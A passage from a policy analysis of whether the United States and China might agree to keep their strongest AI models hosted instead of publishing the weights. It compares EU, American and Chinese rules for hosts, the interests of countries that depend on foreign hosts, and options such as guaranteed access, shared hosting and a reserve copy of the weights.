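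Ansari criticises the Act because its threshold counts only the computing power used in training, although a model can become more capable when it uses more computing power to answer. The criticism is fair, but once a model crosses the threshold, the duties on security and incidents continue for as long as the developer offers it. Ansari also cites Pistillo's finding that the Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems that a company uses only internally.

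The code has two weaknesses for arms control. It asks companies to protect weights against insiders and non-state attackers, but leaves them some choice about which stronger attackers to prepare for. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if a better one is available for download. The American rule had a similar exemption. Both exemptions are sensible because guarding a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model.

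Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act by demanding documents from a developer, testing its model and, if necessary, restricting the model or withdrawing it from the European market. American companies that sell in Europe answer to a foreign authority, which shows that they will accept some outside inspection in return for access to a large market. China has much less of this leverage because the leading American hosts don't sell there. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could not use it to check the work that would most worry a rival.

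### Chinese rules for hosts

Chinese law already requires some of what the hosting commitment would require. Since January 2023, China's rules on synthetic content have required services that generate text, images or sound to verify their users' real identities and to review what users enter and what the service produces. Its cybersecurity law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, although the logs need not contain whole conversations.

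Beijing uses these rules to control what people publish and to trace those who break the law, but the rules would also give it a head start in identifying customers. If Moonshot followed them, Chinese officials could have found the user in the Chengdu surveillance case much more easily than Anthropic could. However, the rules apply to services, so nobody has to verify the identity of someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model and runs it there.

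| Rule | What it requires of a host | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| US control on closed weights (repealed) | A licence, or secure storage, before sending weights abroad | Very little, because licence applications are confidential |
| US rule on remote computing | Checks on who owns large computing customers, and licences for some | Very little, for the same reason |
| White House accord | A safety team, an outside auditor and internal standards | Public announcements |
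| California's SB 53 | Reports of narrowly defined incidents | Safety plans that companies must publish |
| EU AI Act | Protection of weights and reports of serious incidents | The EU can examine foreign hosts that sell there, but other states can't |
| Chinese rules | Identity checks, review of content and network logs | Public lists of registered services |

### Why the United States might agree or refuse

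The United States would give up little by promising to keep its strongest models hosted, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do this for commercial reasons. The companies would keep their paying customers, and Washington can use its own laws to put pressure on the few companies involved. If China made the same promise, American hosts would lose their cheapest competitors. A government that wanted to slow the spread of hacking or weapons skills could support the arrangement for that reason alone.

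But the commitment would also restrict American companies that publish weights, such as Amazon, and a law against publishing them would face the constitutional objection that *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The American analysts Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that Washington should instead support open models more strongly and encourage permissive licences, to counter the influence that China hopes to gain from its own models.

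The administration has also opposed international regulation of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of a February speech by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Kratsios (2026) recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity". The September accord suggests that the White House has since become more concerned about safety. Even so, audits that companies arrange for themselves are far less intrusive than Chinese inspections of an American data centre.

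### Why China publishes its models

The Chinese government has encouraged open release. Its July 2025 plan for global AI governance called for international cooperation on open-source AI and more help for developing countries. Chinese companies were still publishing some of their best models in late 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Publishing model weights suits a country whose companies are slightly behind and short of chips. A foreign ministry that would never send its documents to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines, using chips it supplies itself. A Chinese company would need a great many chips to host its model for the whole world, and the November rule makes them harder to rent abroad. American chip policy therefore gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights, while a hosting commitment would require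 them not to.

If China kept its models closed, it would have to compete with American hosts on quality and trust, and would probably lose foreign users. But it would gain more control over who uses Chinese models, including people who might use them against China. Beijing's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot shows that the government cares where its citizens' data goes, but a domestic hosting rule could protect that data without a treaty. China probably wouldn't sign unless it thought the military threat from open models outweighed their commercial and diplomatic value, or it was offered something in return.

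### Countries that depend on a foreign host

Most countries have no leading AI developer. If both powers stopped publishing weights, these countries would have to rent the best AI from one of them. Suppose Indonesia's finance ministry used an American model to draft its budget. Under standard terms, the host would store those drafts for about a month, and an American court or agency might be able to demand them. The ministry could also lose the service because of a dispute between Indonesia and the United States, or for reasons unrelated to Indonesia, as happened to foreign customers of Fable in June.

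With open weights, the ministry could run the model itself and keep its drafts on its own computers. NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that misuse is harder to monitor when users run models themselves. The privacy that the ministry wants is thus a problem for the arms inspector.

Open weights don't make a country fully independent, because it still needs chips. The November rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as certain transactions are reported. The easiest way for these five countries to get more computing may now be to let an American company build the data centre. That is good for American hosts, but is also likely to make the five governments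 more interested in keeping a model that nobody can switch off.

These countries' views matter even if only the United States and China sign. A developer in a third country could publish a strong model and win the customers whom the two powers had stopped supplying. Opposition would probably grow with time, and a commitment that only a few countries resented in its first year could have many more opponents by its third. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens as it becomes cheaper to reproduce a capability that a leading developer has demonstrated. More actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the gap between what they want and what the governing states will allow widens.

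### Guaranteed access and shared hosting

The signatories could try to win over other countries by guaranteeing them access. A host state would promise to cut off a customer only for breaking agreed rules, and an independent panel would hear appeals. The promise would reassure the finance ministry only if it bound the American government as well as the host and limited who could read the ministry's requests. That limit would conflict with the clauses on logging and screening, though attested classifiers and confidential audits might reduce the conflict if they worked well enough.

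The United States has already tried offering access in return for controls, in the chip provisions of its January 2025 rule. Most countries, including some NATO members, Israel and Singapore, could each import about 790 million units of processing performance over three years, or roughly 50,000 H200s. A local data centre company could get a separate allowance if it accepted security requirements, audits and reporting. Many governments disliked having an ally sort them into tiers, and their protests contributed to the rule's failure. Countries might prefer a guarantee they had helped to negotiate to a quota that Washington could change by itself.

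A second possibility is to host the model in the customer's country under joint supervision. The United Arab Emirates offers a partial example. According to *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, the Emirati company G42 runs a "Regulated Technology Environment" under security rules that both governments agreed on, and is exploring a shared view of its operations with its American partners. This account comes from the two governments, which are partners and both praise the project. Shared hosting would protect a customer from some kinds of cut-off and keep its data under local law, but an inspector would have to guard the weights in more places.

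The National (2026) describes another American-led arrangement, Pax Silica, which brings together countries that have advanced technology companies to secure supplies of minerals, energy and hardware. A group like this could also promise its members hosted access. That would not restrain China, and might lead it to offer open models to every country left out.

A neutral country could hold a copy of the weights, ready to run if the host withdrew its service. The IAEA keeps a similar reserve of nuclear fuel, up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a country can buy if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. That reserve gives countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a reserve model would be out of date within months unless the developer kept replacing it. The stored weights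 would also be an obvious target for thieves.

None of this would offer China much, because it has its own models. But it is short of chips, and the January 2026 rule shows that Washington will sometimes allow their sale on condition that the buyer checks its customers. The United States could license more chips for Chinese hosts that kept their new models closed and admitted inspectors. This would address one of China's main reasons for publishing weights. However, China could keep using the chips if it later left the agreement, and could use them to train military models as well as to serve customers. Washington would therefore probably want to deliver them in small batches, with an inspection before each delivery.
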